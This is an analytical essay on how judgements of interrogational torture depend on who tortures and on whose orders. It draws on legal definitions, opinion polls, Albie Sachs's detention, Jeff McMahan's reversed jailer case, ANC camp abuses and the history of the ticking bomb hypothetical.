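# How judgements of torture depend on who tortures and on whose orders

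## What is being judged, and where assumptions about the torturer enter

Interrogational torture is deliberately inflicting severe pain or suffering on a captive to obtain information. How people judge it depends partly on the suffering and partly on other things, including who the torturer is and who, if anyone, ordered it.

The second kind of dependence can come from what readers assume about the torturer. Suppose a man is tied to a chair, and another man beats him until he reveals where a friend of his is hiding. This description leaves out who is holding the captive, what the friend has done, and whether anyone ordered the beating. Many readers will still have a view of the beating, and in forming it they may well have pictured a particular kind of torturer, such as a secret policeman or a detective looking for a kidnapped child. Two readers who pictured different men can disagree about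 the beating even if they agree on every moral principle.

### Two definitions of torture

The usual starting point in law is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* of 1984. Article 1 defines torture as severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, that someone inflicts intentionally. It must serve a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or else be based on discrimination. Pain that comes only from lawful sanctions does not count. The definition also requires that a public official, or another person acting officially, inflict the pain, or that it happen at such a person's "instigation" or with their "consent or acquiescence".

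The identity of the torturer is part of the Convention's legal definition of torture. A beating by a gangster working for himself isn't covered, however bad it is. If the pain is severe enough, the Convention does cover a beating by a policeman, or by a gangster whom the police knowingly allow to carry it out.

Lawyers accept that the word can have other meanings. UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, notes that many regard Article 1 as a statement of customary international law, but that its second paragraph leaves room for broader concepts in domestic law and other treaties. Philosophers mostly use a broader definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* entry defines torture by three elements: the intentional infliction of extreme physical suffering on a defenceless person who does not consent; a substantial curtailment of that person's autonomy by means of the suffering;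 and, in general, the aim of breaking the person's will. (The entry allows that some purely mental suffering, such as a mock execution, may also qualify.) This definition does not require the torturer to be an official, so a gangster can torture just as a policeman can, and anyone who wants to judge the two differently needs a reason from outside the definition.

The two texts also differ on whether torture could ever be right. Under Article 2 of the United Nations treaty, no exceptional circumstance, including war or public emergency, justifies torture, and neither does a superior's order. The encyclopedia entry treats the moral question as open. Some philosophers hold that torture is inherently wrong but justified in an extreme emergency. The usual example is the ticking bomb case, in which torturing a captive is said to be the only way to find a bomb in time. Some who accept a single act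 of torture in such a case still oppose any law that would permit it.

### From a story to a judgement

Much of this argument relies on hypothetical cases, short invented stories that philosophers and psychologists use to draw out a judgement on one point. The judgement is usually a moral intuition, which means that a sense of the act as right or wrong comes to mind without conscious inference. Someone who reads about the man in the chair and immediately judges the beating wrong has had a moral intuition, whether or not they go on to argue for that judgement.

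A case contains stipulations, which are facts the author tells the reader to take as given, such as "The captive knows where the bomb is." The reader adds background assumptions about things the case does not state. Some assumptions are unavoidable, because no case can specify everything and readers must fill gaps to follow even a short story. This creates a problem for the author, who sees the stipulations and the reader's verdict but not the assumptions that led from one to the other.

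A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by a change in wording or presentation that leaves the facts the same. If one group reads that an interrogation method works nine times in ten and another reads that it fails one time in ten, any difference between their verdicts is a framing effect. Both groups have the same information, so at least one has let the wording sway it. People who condemn a beating by a foreign service and excuse an identical one by their own may be responding to a difference in facts rather than wording, because "foreign service" and "our service" refer to different people, and a reader can reasonably believe different things about them. Whether a shift in judgement is a mistake therefore depends on how the torturer's identity affected it, which can happen in at least three ways.

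### Inference from trust

A reader may use the torturer's identity as evidence about facts the story leaves out, such as whether the victim is the right man, whether there is no other way to learn what he knows, and whether the torture will stop once he has told them.

Small differences in trust can greatly affect the judgement, because the doubts multiply. Suppose a reader thinks torture defensible only if the answer to all three questions is yes. She puts the chance of each yes at 90% for a service she trusts and 60% for one she distrusts. If the three answers are independent, the chance that all of them are yes is about 73% for the trusted service and about 22% for the other. The figures are invented, and independence is a simplification, since a real service that is careless about one thing is probably careless about the rest. Still, such a reader could apply the same principle consistently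 to both services and, because her estimates differ, approve of a beating by one and condemn a beating by the other.

When it works like that, the torturer's identity is a reason. It stops being a good one if the trust has nothing behind it. The beliefs people bring to these cases are not always careful ones: in two survey experiments with American adults, *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022) found that the great majority did not endorse the argument that torture doesn't work, and believed that it works quickly. The inference also loses its place if the author has already stipulated the facts in question. A reader who has learned that the captive is certainly the right man, and who goes on doubting it because of who caught him, is judging some other case. (A stubborn reader might answer that no one in a real cell ever has that certainty. That is an objection to the case,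 and a serious one, but it applies whoever the torturer is.)

Trust does not matter to everyone either. For people who believe, in line with the Convention, that torture is wrong in all circumstances, the chance that the interrogators have the right man does not affect whether they may torture him.

### Favouring the ingroup

An ingroup is a group the person judging belongs to, here usually a nation. Someone may judge a torturer less harshly simply because he belongs to their ingroup, and not because of anything they believe about the facts. A study can test this by keeping the facts the same and swapping the torturer's and captive's nations. If a reader accepts that the captive is guilty, the need is real and the force is the same in both versions, but still excuses only her own country's interrogators, then her trust in them cannot explain the difference.

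Judging torture more leniently because the interrogators are compatriots is the clearest candidate for a bias. Special duties to compatriots would not justify this leniency. Such duties may make it right to care more about saving compatriots, but that concerns whom the torture protects, and it would apply equally to a foreign service that tortured a man to save the same lives.

In practice loyalty and trust are hard to separate, since people may trust their own country's service because it is theirs. A reader who does this seems to reason from an estimate to a conclusion, but the estimate itself comes from loyalty. An experiment that changes only the torturer's nationality and leaves the surrounding facts open will measure loyalty and trust together, and the result alone cannot show how much each contributed.

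Loyalty to the captive can also affect judgements of torture. +972 Magazine's *Views on torture split along ethnic lines, Israeli poll finds* reports that the Israel Democracy Institute, a research body, found significant ethno-religious divides over whom it is permissible to torture. If a study changes the victim whenever it changes the torturer, it confounds the effects of the two.

### Treating an order as a transfer of responsibility

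If the man using his fists has a written order from his commander, a reader may feel that the beating has become the commander's doing and that the man himself is little more than an instrument.

Whether this is a reason or a bias depends on what the reader thinks the order changes. An order can carry information, since a commander may know things about the captive that the subordinate does not. A reader who relies on this is again inferring from trust, this time trust in the chain of command. An order can also be an excuse. A soldier who faces prison for refusing, or who sincerely and not unreasonably believes the order lawful, is less to blame than one who volunteers. The order is then a sound reason to blame the soldier less, but the captive suffers the same pain and the beating is no more permissible.

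A commander can take on responsibility for torture without reducing the subordinate's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Two people who push a car over a cliff are not each half to blame for it. The Convention also contradicts the idea that an order transfers responsibility. An official's instigation is one of the things that can make an act torture in the legal sense, so the order that seems to relieve the gangster of responsibility is also what brings his act under the treaty.

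### Public support for torture

In many polls, a large minority, sometimes a majority, accepts torture in some form. The most recent survey here is from Russia, where the Levada Center, an independent pollster, interviewed 1,603 people in their homes in April 2024, a month after the terrorist attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow. *Public opinion on capital punishment and the use of torture* reports that 47% thought the torture of detainees permissible in some cases, with 25% allowing it only when it can save lives and 22% only against people who have committed a serious violent crime. Another 35% called it unacceptable under any circumstances, and 18% had no opinion. In an earlier Levada poll, which the broadcaster RFE/RL reported in 2019, 60% said torture was never acceptable and 30% approved of it in specific cases. Some of the change may reflect the setting, because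 Levada asked the 2024 questions in the context of the attack and respondents probably had particular detainees in mind.

The US public was almost evenly split on torture in late 2016. In Pew Research Center's *Americans divided in views of use of torture in U.S. anti-terror efforts* (2017), 48% of 4,265 adults said that in some circumstances "the use of torture is acceptable in U.S. anti-terrorism efforts", and 49% said that it is not acceptable in any circumstances.

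The widest recent comparison is a 2019 survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), with 16,288 people aged 20 to 35 in 16 countries and territories. *Millennials on War* (Ipsos, 2019) reports that, in one half of the sample, 41% said "torturing captured enemy combatants" is "acceptable under some circumstances" and 55% said it is "never acceptable". In the other half, who were first told that international agreements ban torture, 37% accepted it. According to ICRC figures for the half without that reminder, the share answering "never acceptable" ranged from 71% in Syria and Colombia down to 29% in Nigeria and 23% in Israel. It was 66% in Switzerland, 59% in Britain, 52% in Russia and 44% in the United States. Because the respondents were all young adults, these figures are not strictly comparable with the national polls.

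An earlier ICRC survey, from 2016, included a purpose in the question. Asked about torturing a captured enemy combatant "to obtain important military information", 36% of respondents accepted it, 48% rejected it and 16% did not know. In 1999, 66% had rejected it, according to the ICRC. The ICRC summary also reports that two thirds of respondents in 2016 called torture wrong when the alternative answer was that it is simply part of war. Evidently, a fair number of people thought torture wrong but would not rule it out when the question specified a captive and a purpose.

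American pollsters have specified other captives and other purposes for torture. In March 2016, Reuters and Ipsos asked whether torture can be justified "against terrorists to obtain information about terrorism" (The Washington Times, 2016). A quarter of respondents said often, 38% said sometimes and 15% said never. In April 2014, YouGov (2014) asked whether "the use of torture against suspected terrorists" is ever justified, describing the suspects as people who "may know details about future terrorist attacks against the US"; 16% said always and 33% said sometimes.

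| Survey | Who tortures | Who the captive is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levada Center, 2024 | not stated | detainees; in one answer, serious violent criminals | in one answer, saving lives |
| Ipsos for the ICRC, 2019 | not stated | captured enemy combatants | not stated |
| Pew Research Center, late 2016 | the United States | not stated | anti-terrorism efforts |
| ICRC, 2016 | not stated | a captured enemy combatant | important military information |
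| Reuters/Ipsos, March 2016 | not stated | terrorists | information about terrorism |
| YouGov, April 2014 | not stated | suspected terrorists who may know of attacks | not stated, though information is implied |

Only Pew told respondents who would do the torturing, and none of these questions mentions anyone ordering it. The questions also differ on whether the captive is guilty. Reuters and Ipsos asked about "terrorists", which assumes the interrogators have the right man, while YouGov asked about suspects who may know something, which leaves both their guilt and their knowledge uncertain. The questions don't specify the method of torture either, though it seems to affect people's answers. In YouGov's *Most Americans think torture can be justified*, from December 2014, only 24% said that torture of suspected terrorists is never justified, but hardly anyone accepted "rectal feeding", a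 practice revealed in a US Senate report on the CIA's treatment of detainees. Nor do pollsters find out which circumstances people have in mind when they answer "some circumstances". *Measuring Support for Torture* criticises the standard questions more generally for leaving out several morally relevant factors that are likely to influence opinion.

Levada's survey offers weak evidence for the trust route. Among those who disapprove of Vladimir Putin as president, 46% rejected torture outright, against 35% of all respondents, as one would expect if people who distrust the state also distrust its interrogators. But older people and those who get their news from YouTube were also more inclined to reject torture, and the groups may overlap. The American figures do not fit the simplest version of the idea. Pew did its fieldwork under a Democratic president, yet 71% of Republicans and Republican-leaning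 independents accepted torture in some circumstances, while 67% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents accepted it in none. If trust explains that gap, it must be trust in the army or the intelligence services, not in the president.

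## A prisoner of apartheid and his jailer with the roles reversed

Albie Sachs was a white lawyer in Cape Town who opposed apartheid and defended people charged under South Africa's racial and security laws. In 1963 the security police held him in solitary confinement for 168 days without trial. They arrested him again in 1966 and tortured him by depriving him of sleep, according to Africa Is a Country's *What comes after liberation?* (2025). Sachs later helped the African National Congress (ANC), the leading movement against apartheid, write rules on the treatment of captives, and Nelson Mandela appointed him to the country's Constitutional Court.

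### The interrogation of Albie Sachs

In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, an American educational foundation, Sachs described what happened to him in 1966. About eight men worked in relays. One group shouted at him and banged the table for ten minutes, sat in silence for 45, then made way for another. This went on through the afternoon and the night. Sachs asked for food and is convinced they put something in it. Early in the morning he fell off his chair. The men poured water over him and lifted him back, and Colonel Theunis Swanepoel, who was in charge, pushed his eyelids open each time he closed them.

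By about midday Sachs had decided to say something. He began by dictating that he was making the statement under duress. Swanepoel wrote this down, then left that page out when he gave Sachs the statement to sign. Sachs had been out of the struggle for two years and told the police nothing of value. But he says that something inside him broke and that he has never got over it. In 1988 he lost his right arm when South African agents put a bomb in his car, and he considers the interrogation much worse.

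In a shorter account for the Bush Center in Texas, Sachs counted six interrogators, but the two versions otherwise agree well. They also fit what is known about police methods at the time. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the abuses of the apartheid years, found that the police shifted markedly in 1964 towards using teams who worked in relays and deprived detainees of sleep.

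Decades later, Sachs gave the keynote address at a conference where philosophers were speaking about torture, and told his audience that he could not attend their sessions. In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan reports that Sachs thought it would be "horrific" to discuss torture by "concocting imaginary situations". Sachs argued that people in a society that still remembers what its own government did cannot turn that experience into invented cases and weigh profits and losses like bookkeepers. He also thought the invented cases were unrepresentative, because there is no ticking bomb nearby in "99.9 percent" of real cases (presumably a figure of speech), and there was none in his own.

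### McMahan's jailer

McMahan begins his reply by pointing out that Sachs relies on moral intuition too. Sachs's address consists largely of true stories that move the listener to condemn what the police did. McMahan doubts that the stories are effective because they are true, since J. M. Coetzee's novel *Waiting for the Barbarians* has invented scenes of torture that he finds even more harrowing. He thinks Sachs's stories move people because an innocent and unusually admirable man is suffering at the hands of a cruel regime with evil ends.

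To show this, McMahan keeps Sachs's words about the water and the thick fingers but changes the speaker. He imagines them as the recollections of a jailer and torturer who worked for the apartheid regime. Someone has beaten the jailer and kept him awake to make him reveal the location of keys that would free ANC members from the cells where they are being tortured. McMahan says his own intuitive reaction would be "quite different". He adds that one could still claim that beating the jailer was wrong, but would have to argue for it rather than rely on the reader's emotions.

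McMahan cites no survey, but it would be surprising if most opponents of apartheid reacted to both stories the same way. It is harder to say what the change in reaction means. In a role-reversal test, people judge a case again with the parties swapped and everything else unchanged. In a strict reversal of Sachs's case, ANC interrogators would keep a harmless government lawyer awake all night to get outdated names out of him, and probably few people would find that any better than what Swanepoel did.

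McMahan's version changes much more. The victim is now a torturer, whereas Sachs was innocent. The people torturing him aim to rescue others from torture, not to defend white supremacy as the police did, and they presumably act for a liberation movement instead of a repressive state. Information about the keys would help the rescue, whereas Sachs's information was two years old. The reader has also got to know Sachs, but knows only the worst thing about the jailer.

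That last change can affect a reader's feelings without giving any reason for a different verdict. McMahan makes a similar point about another of Sachs's stories, in which a police torturer, Sergeant Benzien, wept when the Truth and Reconciliation Commission made him confront what he had done. McMahan says a veteran of a just war would probably weep too if he had to show a dead enemy's family how he had used his bayonet, and this would not prove that the killing was wrong. Similarly, a reader's lack of sympathy for the jailer does not prove that beating him is right.

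McMahan also never says who beats the jailer. Most readers will assume it is ANC fighters, but the story might strike them differently if they pictured a gang that wanted one of the prisoners for itself.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more informative comparison would start with one story and change one part of it at a time. Suppose ANC fighters beat the jailer until he tells them where the keys are. Suppose also that he tortures the prisoners, that he knows where the keys are, that nothing else will get the prisoners out, and that the beating will stop as soon as he answers.

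| Single change to the story | What a different verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| The captive is a cleaner who has seen the keys, knows nothing about the torture and takes the fighters for robbers. | The captive's responsibility matters. |
| The fighters want the keys to the prison's safe and will leave the prisoners where they are. | The aim matters. If the verdict stays the same, the reader may think the jailer deserves a beating anyway. |
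| Security policemen who have turned against the jailer beat him to free the prisoners. | The reader favours the ANC or dislikes the police, since the relevant facts are the same. |
| The story omits what the jailer knows, whether there is another way and when the beating will stop. | The reader does not simply assume that the fighters have these things right. |
| The jailer tells the story himself, in Sachs's words. | Sympathy for the narrator affects the verdict, which would be a framing effect. |

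To detect trust, a researcher would have to vary both who tortures and whether the story stipulates that the torturers have the right man and will stop in time. If readers excuse the ANC fighters and the policemen equally when the story settles these facts, but excuse only the fighters when it leaves them open, they are trusting the ANC on both points.

### Liability and the lesser evil

McMahan does not analyse the jailer's case further, but the theory he sets out later in the essay fits it closely. Under this theory, a person is liable to a harm if he is responsible for a wrongful threat and has therefore lost the right not to suffer that harm when it is needed to avert the threat. The jailer is responsible for the torture in the cells, so beating him to stop it might not violate his rights. Sachs kept his right not to be harmed in this way because he was not responsible for any wrongful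 threat.

Liability is different from desert. If someone deserves to suffer, his suffering can be an end in itself, and McMahan finds the idea that anyone deserves torture repellent. Harm justified by liability must avert the threat or be an unavoidable side effect of averting it. A jailer who doesn't know where the keys are is therefore not liable to be beaten for them, however many prisoners he has tortured. Nor is he liable to be beaten only to get the safe open.

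The other justification McMahan discusses is the lesser-evil justification. It can permit harming someone who still has the right not to be harmed, if doing so prevents much greater harm. A consequentialist, who thinks only results count, could endorse torturing one innocent person for 100 minutes to spare another 101 minutes of the same torture. A lesser-evil justification requires a far larger difference because it has to override a right the victim still has.

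When the person tortured is liable, the harm prevented need not be greater than the harm inflicted. McMahan imagines a captured terrorist whose subordinates are torturing one innocent person on his orders, in a place only he can reveal. He thinks it could be permissible to torture the terrorist to find the victim, even if the terrorist had to suffer more than the victim. Someone who shares this intuition cannot be relying on a sum of harms, so Sachs's complaint about bookkeeping does not apply to at least this argument.

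Responsibility comes in degrees, and McMahan allows liability and lesser-evil justifications to be combined. Suppose that averting a disaster requires 100 units of suffering, and that a man who is slightly responsible for the threat is liable to only 80 of them. If the stakes would justify imposing the other 20 on an innocent bystander as the lesser evil, they can justify imposing them on the man himself. Degrees of responsibility could matter in a prison, where a warder who only brings the food is presumably liable to less suffering than the man who administers the electric shocks.

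If liability alone explained the reaction to the jailer, that reaction would reverse if a cleaner took his place or if the fighters were trying to rob the safe. Changing the torturers or the narrator would make no difference as long as the facts stayed the same. But this explanation assumes that a person can become liable to torture, which an absolutist denies.

### The rebels and the pain device

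McMahan argues against the absolutist with another invented case, a fuller version of one he used in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (2008). An agent of a vicious regime has taken a captured rebel to an island a hundred yards offshore. To make the rebel inform on his comrades, the agent is using a device that causes agony at a distance without bodily damage. Other rebels reach the shore with rifles and an identical device, but they need an hour to get a boat. They can stand by while the captive suffers, shoot the agent, or use their device to incapacitate him with an hour of agony until they arrive.

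McMahan starts from the view, which most people accept, that the rebels may shoot the agent dead if nothing else would stop him. He argues that an hour of pain would be proportionate, because it is no worse than what the agent would otherwise do to his victim. He then applies the necessity constraint, which forbids a more harmful means when a less harmful one would work equally well. For a man with a long and happy life ahead of him, death is worse than an hour of agony, so shooting him would be wrong. Leaving the innocent rebel to suffer would also be wrong. McMahan concludes that the rebels are morally required to use the device, and he calls this "obviously true".

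An absolutist might answer that disabling an attacker with pain isn't torture. McMahan replies that nobody would hesitate to call the agent's actions torture, and that the rebels do much the same to him. The agent inflicts pain to make someone do something, while the rebels inflict it to stop someone from doing something. McMahan finds it hard to see why an absolute ban should cover only the agent.

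The two cases also differ in that the agent's victim is a captive, while the agent is free and in the middle of an attack when the pain begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of torture requires a defenceless victim, so it is doubtful that the rebels torture anyone in that sense. They are certainly not torturing him for interrogation, because they want no information from him. The example strongly supports the claim that deliberately inflicting agony can be permissible, but it gives weaker support to the claim that one may beat a man in a cell until he talks.

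McMahan recognises part of this gap. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's distinction between eliminative harm, which removes a threat, and opportunistic harm, which uses the person as a means to something else. The rebels would be just as well off if the agent had never existed, whereas the fighters who want the keys need their jailer for his information. McMahan accepts that opportunistic harm is generally harder to justify, but he denies that the guilty are immune to it. Otherwise a bomber would be liable to agony while he was planting his bomb but immune once he had hidden it. That seems right, though an absolutist could accept that the bomber remains liable to many harms and still rule out breaking his will.

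The judgement of the island case also depends on who is in the wrong. Suppose the captive were a torturer like the jailer, his interrogator were a rebel trying to free prisoners, and policemen on the shore had the device. By McMahan's reasoning, the interrogator might be acting permissibly, and the policemen would then be wrong to stop him, even though the physical acts on the shore would be the same. In both versions, the people on the shore would probably believe they were rescuing an innocent comrade from a criminal, and they would reach the right answer by applying the theory only if that belief were true.

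### The ANC's own prisoners

Liability explains a good deal of the shift from Sachs to the jailer, but only once the reader has accepted certain facts. McMahan describes what the jailer does and what the keys are for. He does not say that the jailer knows where the keys are, that there is no other way to free the prisoners, or that the captors will stop once they have the keys. A reader who excuses the beating has probably assumed all this, which is easier if the captors belong to a movement with a just cause. Readers can check that trust against the ANC's record.

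In *When the ANC stood up against torture* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), Sachs recalls visiting the ANC's headquarters in Zambia in 1983. Oliver Tambo, who led the ANC in exile, asked him for rules on treating agents the South African government had sent to infiltrate and destroy the movement. Sachs answered that this would be easy because international standards already banned torture, but Tambo told him, "We use torture."

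*The Liberation Movements from 1960 to 1990*, a chapter of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report, describes torture by the ANC's security department. In 1979 the ANC set up a detention camp in Angola, known as Quatro. Two years later it believed it had uncovered a network of government spies, and members of the department tortured suspects to make them confess. The head of the department, Mzwai Piliso, admitted that he had taken part in beating suspects after the discovery of an assassination plot, and said he had wanted information "at any cost". The interrogators beat the suspects on the soles of their feet. Gabriel Mthembu, who commanded Quatro, told the Commission that suspects were thought to have information that could lead to the death or arrest of comrades, and described the possible use of force as "a preventative measure".

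One of the suspects, Timothy Seremane, was a camp commander. The ANC accused him of being a police agent who had helped the South African army destroy one of its camps. According to Mthembu, Seremane did not readily confess, and interrogators beat him to make him admit the truth. A military tribunal tried him, apparently without a defence lawyer, and the ANC executed him. The Commission found that ANC officers had tortured Seremane, but it could not establish whether he had been a spy. The ANC acknowledged that some of the others arrested at that time had been falsely implicated or had only been ill-disciplined.

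Seremane's brother Joe had been a political prisoner and had survived torture. He told the Commission that his own suffering was nothing compared with the way Timothy died, and he spoke of betrayal by "compatriots and comrades". He could compare torture by the enemy with torture by his own side, and belonging to the torturers' movement seems to have made his judgement harsher, because he expected better of it.

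How common the torture was depends on whom one counts. The Commission's chapter says that the ANC did not use torture in a "systematic or widespread way", that a limited number of people in the security department were responsible, and that it was not ANC policy. Later findings by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission say that suspected agents were "routinely subjected to torture". Both can be true, because most ANC members in most years had nothing to do with torture, but anyone the security department suspected of spying was in serious danger of it. The second finding is the relevant one for a reader deciding whether to trust the people holding the jailer, because the jailer is already their captive.

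The ANC also tried to stop the torture. At a 1985 conference in Kabwe, Zambia, it adopted a code of conduct that Sachs had helped to draft. The code set up three tiers of tribunal and gave the accused a defence and forms of appeal. The Mail & Guardian's *Sachs tells how he crafted ANC's code of conduct* (2007) quotes Sachs as saying that these measures "immediately" had an impact on the treatment of captives. According to the security department's own report, severe beatings occurred particularly before 1985, which suggests some improvement. But the Commission also took statements from people who reported torture between 1986 and 1989. The Motsuenyane inquiry, an independent commission that Mandela appointed in 1993, found that the official responsible for protecting detainees under the code had not been effective.

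The two sides were not equivalent. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission held the state's security forces responsible for gross violations "on a massive scale". It regarded the ANC's struggle as legitimate and praised the movement for investigating itself, a step it called unprecedented for a liberation movement. So a reader has some reason to trust the ANC more than Swanepoel's men. But the case for the jailer's beating depends on whether interrogators have the right captive and will use no more force than they need, and a just cause is weak evidence of either. The Commission distinguished a just war from just means, and found no cause "so just that torture can be justified in fighting for it".

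### The best case for Sachs

McMahan thinks that Sachs's stated reasons for an absolute ban contain little argument. Sachs says that ANC members would have become like their torturers if they had tortured them, and that there are some things human beings just don't do to one another. McMahan answers that a police officer who kills a murderer to save the victim does not become a murderer, and that defenders of apartheid could have talked about their core values just as sincerely. These are good objections to what Sachs said, but the record of the camps supports a better argument, which Sachs was well placed to make.

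Piliso and Mthembu believed roughly what McMahan asks his readers to believe about the jailer. They were fighting a cruel regime, they took their captives to be its agents, and they thought the information would save lives. If someone had told them to torture only people who were liable to it, they would probably have said they already were. Even a true principle can give little protection when the people applying it are frightened and sure of their cause. If Sachs's objection is that a story like the jailer's presents as settled fact the beliefs that interrogators most often get wrong, it is a serious objection.

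McMahan replies that uncertainty affects all defensive violence. A soldier may also shoot the wrong man, and Sachs supported an armed struggle. McMahan accepts that the risk of error is generally much greater with torture, but he calls this a difference of degree. However, a soldier who returns fire has at least some evidence of liability before he shoots, whereas the interrogators in the camps were often using pain to obtain the confession that was supposed to show that the captive was a spy.

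McMahan's own theory also condemns that practice, and he would have the law ban torture without exception. The remaining dispute is whether it is useful to ask about the rare case in which the captors really do know. McMahan thinks it is, because someone might one day face such a case and need moral guidance. Other writers support Sachs's objection. Kim Lane Scheppele (2010), in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, argues that once people accept the usual hypothetical, they start debating how high the stakes must be.

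Yet the ANC itself considered a hypothetical case at its Kabwe conference. In *Soft Vengeance*, a 1991 interview with the journalist Beatrix Campbell, Sachs said the conference had discussed a captive with crucial information about an imminent attack. Delegates were asked whether prolonged interrogation, without torture or violence, might be permissible, and they gave "an emphatic no". In his later article, Sachs says the question was about "intensive methods" in emergencies, a phrase he regarded as a euphemism for torture, but he reports the same answer.

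So Sachs's experience suggests that people can discuss invented cases without avoiding the facts. The delegates also supplied background assumptions, which they drew from knowing the people who would do the interrogating. One said that if the security forces were given any leeway, they would never stop there. Some delegates were soldiers in the ANC's armed wing, to which most of the victims described in Amnesty International's *Torture, ill-treatment and executions in African National Congress camps* (1992) had also belonged.

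## What the ticking bomb story assumes about the torturer

Unlike the delegates at Kabwe, who knew the people who would do the interrogating, readers of a ticking bomb case know only what its author tells them. Most authors describe the bomb carefully and say almost nothing about the torturer.

### From a politician's order to a nuclear bomb

An early and influential version appears in Michael Walzer's *Political Action* (1973). The essay is about "dirty hands", the idea that a politician can do the right thing and still be guilty of a moral wrong. Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. The man has always opposed the war and sincerely wants peace, though he also knows that the promise helps him. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. The first decision he faces is whether to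 have a captured rebel leader tortured. Bombs in apartment buildings are due to explode within 24 hours, and the prisoner "knows or probably knows" where they are.

The politician orders the torture, although he believes that torture is always wrong and often said so during his campaign. Walzer thinks the politician has committed a moral crime, and that his willingness to admit and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for politics and not too good for it.

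Another example in the essay shows that the politician's character matters to the verdict. A candidate has to decide whether to make a corrupt deal with a ward boss to win an important election. Walzer says that we want this candidate, rather than just anyone, to make the deal because he has scruples about it. But Walzer doesn't say who will carry out the politician's order in the bomb story, whether they have tortured before, or whether they find the bombs. He also leaves open whether the captive is responsible for the bombing campaign, and suggests in a footnote that the captive may have opposed it at rebel meetings.

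In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue described a far more extreme case, which fellow philosopher Fritz Allhoff quotes in *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?*, a blog post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre. A fanatic who would rather die than cooperate has hidden a nuclear bomb in central Paris. There is no time to evacuate the city, and the authorities can stop the explosion only by torturing him until he reveals where the bomb is. In a passage that Common Dreams (2009) quotes, Shue even rules out a technical fault, specifying that the wiring is not backwards and the mechanism is not jammed. Shue mentions no politician or interrogator.

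Shue used this case to argue against torture in practice. He concluded that the gap between such invented cases and real ones was a further reason to keep the ban and make torture an international crime. Michael Levin used a similar case in Newsweek in 1982 to argue the opposite. In Levin's *On Torture* (reposted in 2018), a terrorist has hidden an atomic bomb in Manhattan, set to explode at noon on July 4. The terrorist is in custody by ten that morning but will not say where the bomb is. Levin asks what "we" should do, and answers that torture is sometimes "morally mandatory".

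The nuclear version is older than Walzer's essay. Scheppele quotes a 1961 magazine article by the constitutional lawyer Charles Black, who imagined an atom bomb ticking in a city while the man who knew its location "sat grinning and silent" in a county police station twenty miles away. Later writers imagined a nuclear bomb in an elementary school, or a terrorist with a suitcase of smallpox virus. Scheppele says that nearly everyone who uses the hypothetical justifies torture in at least some cases, and that Black is the only exception she knows of.

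The most explicit version is in Allhoff's *A Defense of Torture* (2005). Law enforcement officers have caught a terrorist, and they know six things with certainty:

- He is responsible for the bomb.
- He knows how to defuse it.
- There is no other way to defuse it.
- His information will make defusing it certain.
- He will not talk without torture.
- Under torture he will give the right details and no others.

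| Version | Who orders the torture | Who tortures | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 1961 | not stated | not stated | the man knows where the bomb is |
| Walzer, 1973 | a politician who believes torture is always wrong | not stated | the captive knows or probably knows where the bombs are |
| Shue, 1978 | not stated | not stated | the captive set the bomb, it will work, and torture is the only hope |
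| Levin, 1982 | "we" | "we" | the captive hid the bomb and won't say where |
| Allhoff, 2005 | not stated | law enforcement | all six facts, with certainty |

The stakes have also changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that the danger in Walzer's original case is far less extreme than in his later work on "supreme emergency", where only something close to catastrophe can override a deep moral constraint. McMahan thinks other writers' changes to Walzer's case made it less realistic but more useful for moral reflection. Those changes also removed the one person whose character the reader could judge. A reader of Levin's version has to decide who "we" are, and will probably picture officers from her own side.

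### The ideal torturer

Critics object that the unseen torturer in the ticking bomb story has to be an ideal one. He must be certain of the facts, skilled enough to get the truth in time, reluctant to cause pain, and able to torture once and then stop.

Jamie Mayerfeld's *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (2008) mainly criticises the assumption that the interrogators are certain. Mayerfeld argues that torture would be a grave wrong unless they were fully certain that their captive took part in the attack and was holding back the information needed to stop it. His example of full certainty is his own knowledge that Helsinki lies north of Athens. Criminal courts require only proof beyond reasonable doubt, a lower standard, and they convict some innocent people. Interrogators in a ticking bomb case could not meet even that standard, because there is no time for a trial.

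Mayerfeld thinks readers overlook this because they are used to fiction. A novelist or film director can show us the terrorist planting the bomb and even tell us what he is thinking. We then judge the interrogator as though he had seen it too. Scheppele adds that a real interrogator is likely to have only vague information, which makes it tempting to torture someone to find out whether there is a threat.

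The literary scholar Elaine Scarry made a similar objection in a 2004 reply to the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who had proposed that judges issue warrants for torture. She pointed out that after September 2001 the United States detained thousands of foreigners as suspected terrorists and charged almost none of them with a terrorist offence. She asked whether interrogators would find the one person who knew about the bomb, or would first be certain and wrong thousands of times. Her comparison is rough, since officials did not think each of those detainees knew about a ticking bomb, but it shows how unreliable suspicion can be when officials are frightened.

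Mayerfeld's requirement of full certainty is very strict, and McMahan's comparison with soldiers, who may also kill the wrong person, applies here too. To keep the requirement, Mayerfeld has to hold that torturing an innocent person by mistake is worse than shooting one by mistake, or wrong in some special way. Plenty of people would agree, but that is a further moral claim, and showing that the story is unrealistic does not establish it. Mayerfeld's point about fiction is sound whatever standard of proof one prefers.

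The story also assumes that the torturer is skilled. Shue's fanatic is willing to die, and Levin's terrorist has to give in within two hours. An ordinary person, however desperate, would probably not know how to get either of them to give in. The philosopher Bob Brecher raised this problem in *Torture and the Ticking Bomb* (2007) under the heading "Who tortures?" He argued that the real question is what you would have a professional torturer do on your behalf, although people often ask what *you* would do. Torture would be part of that professional's normal work.

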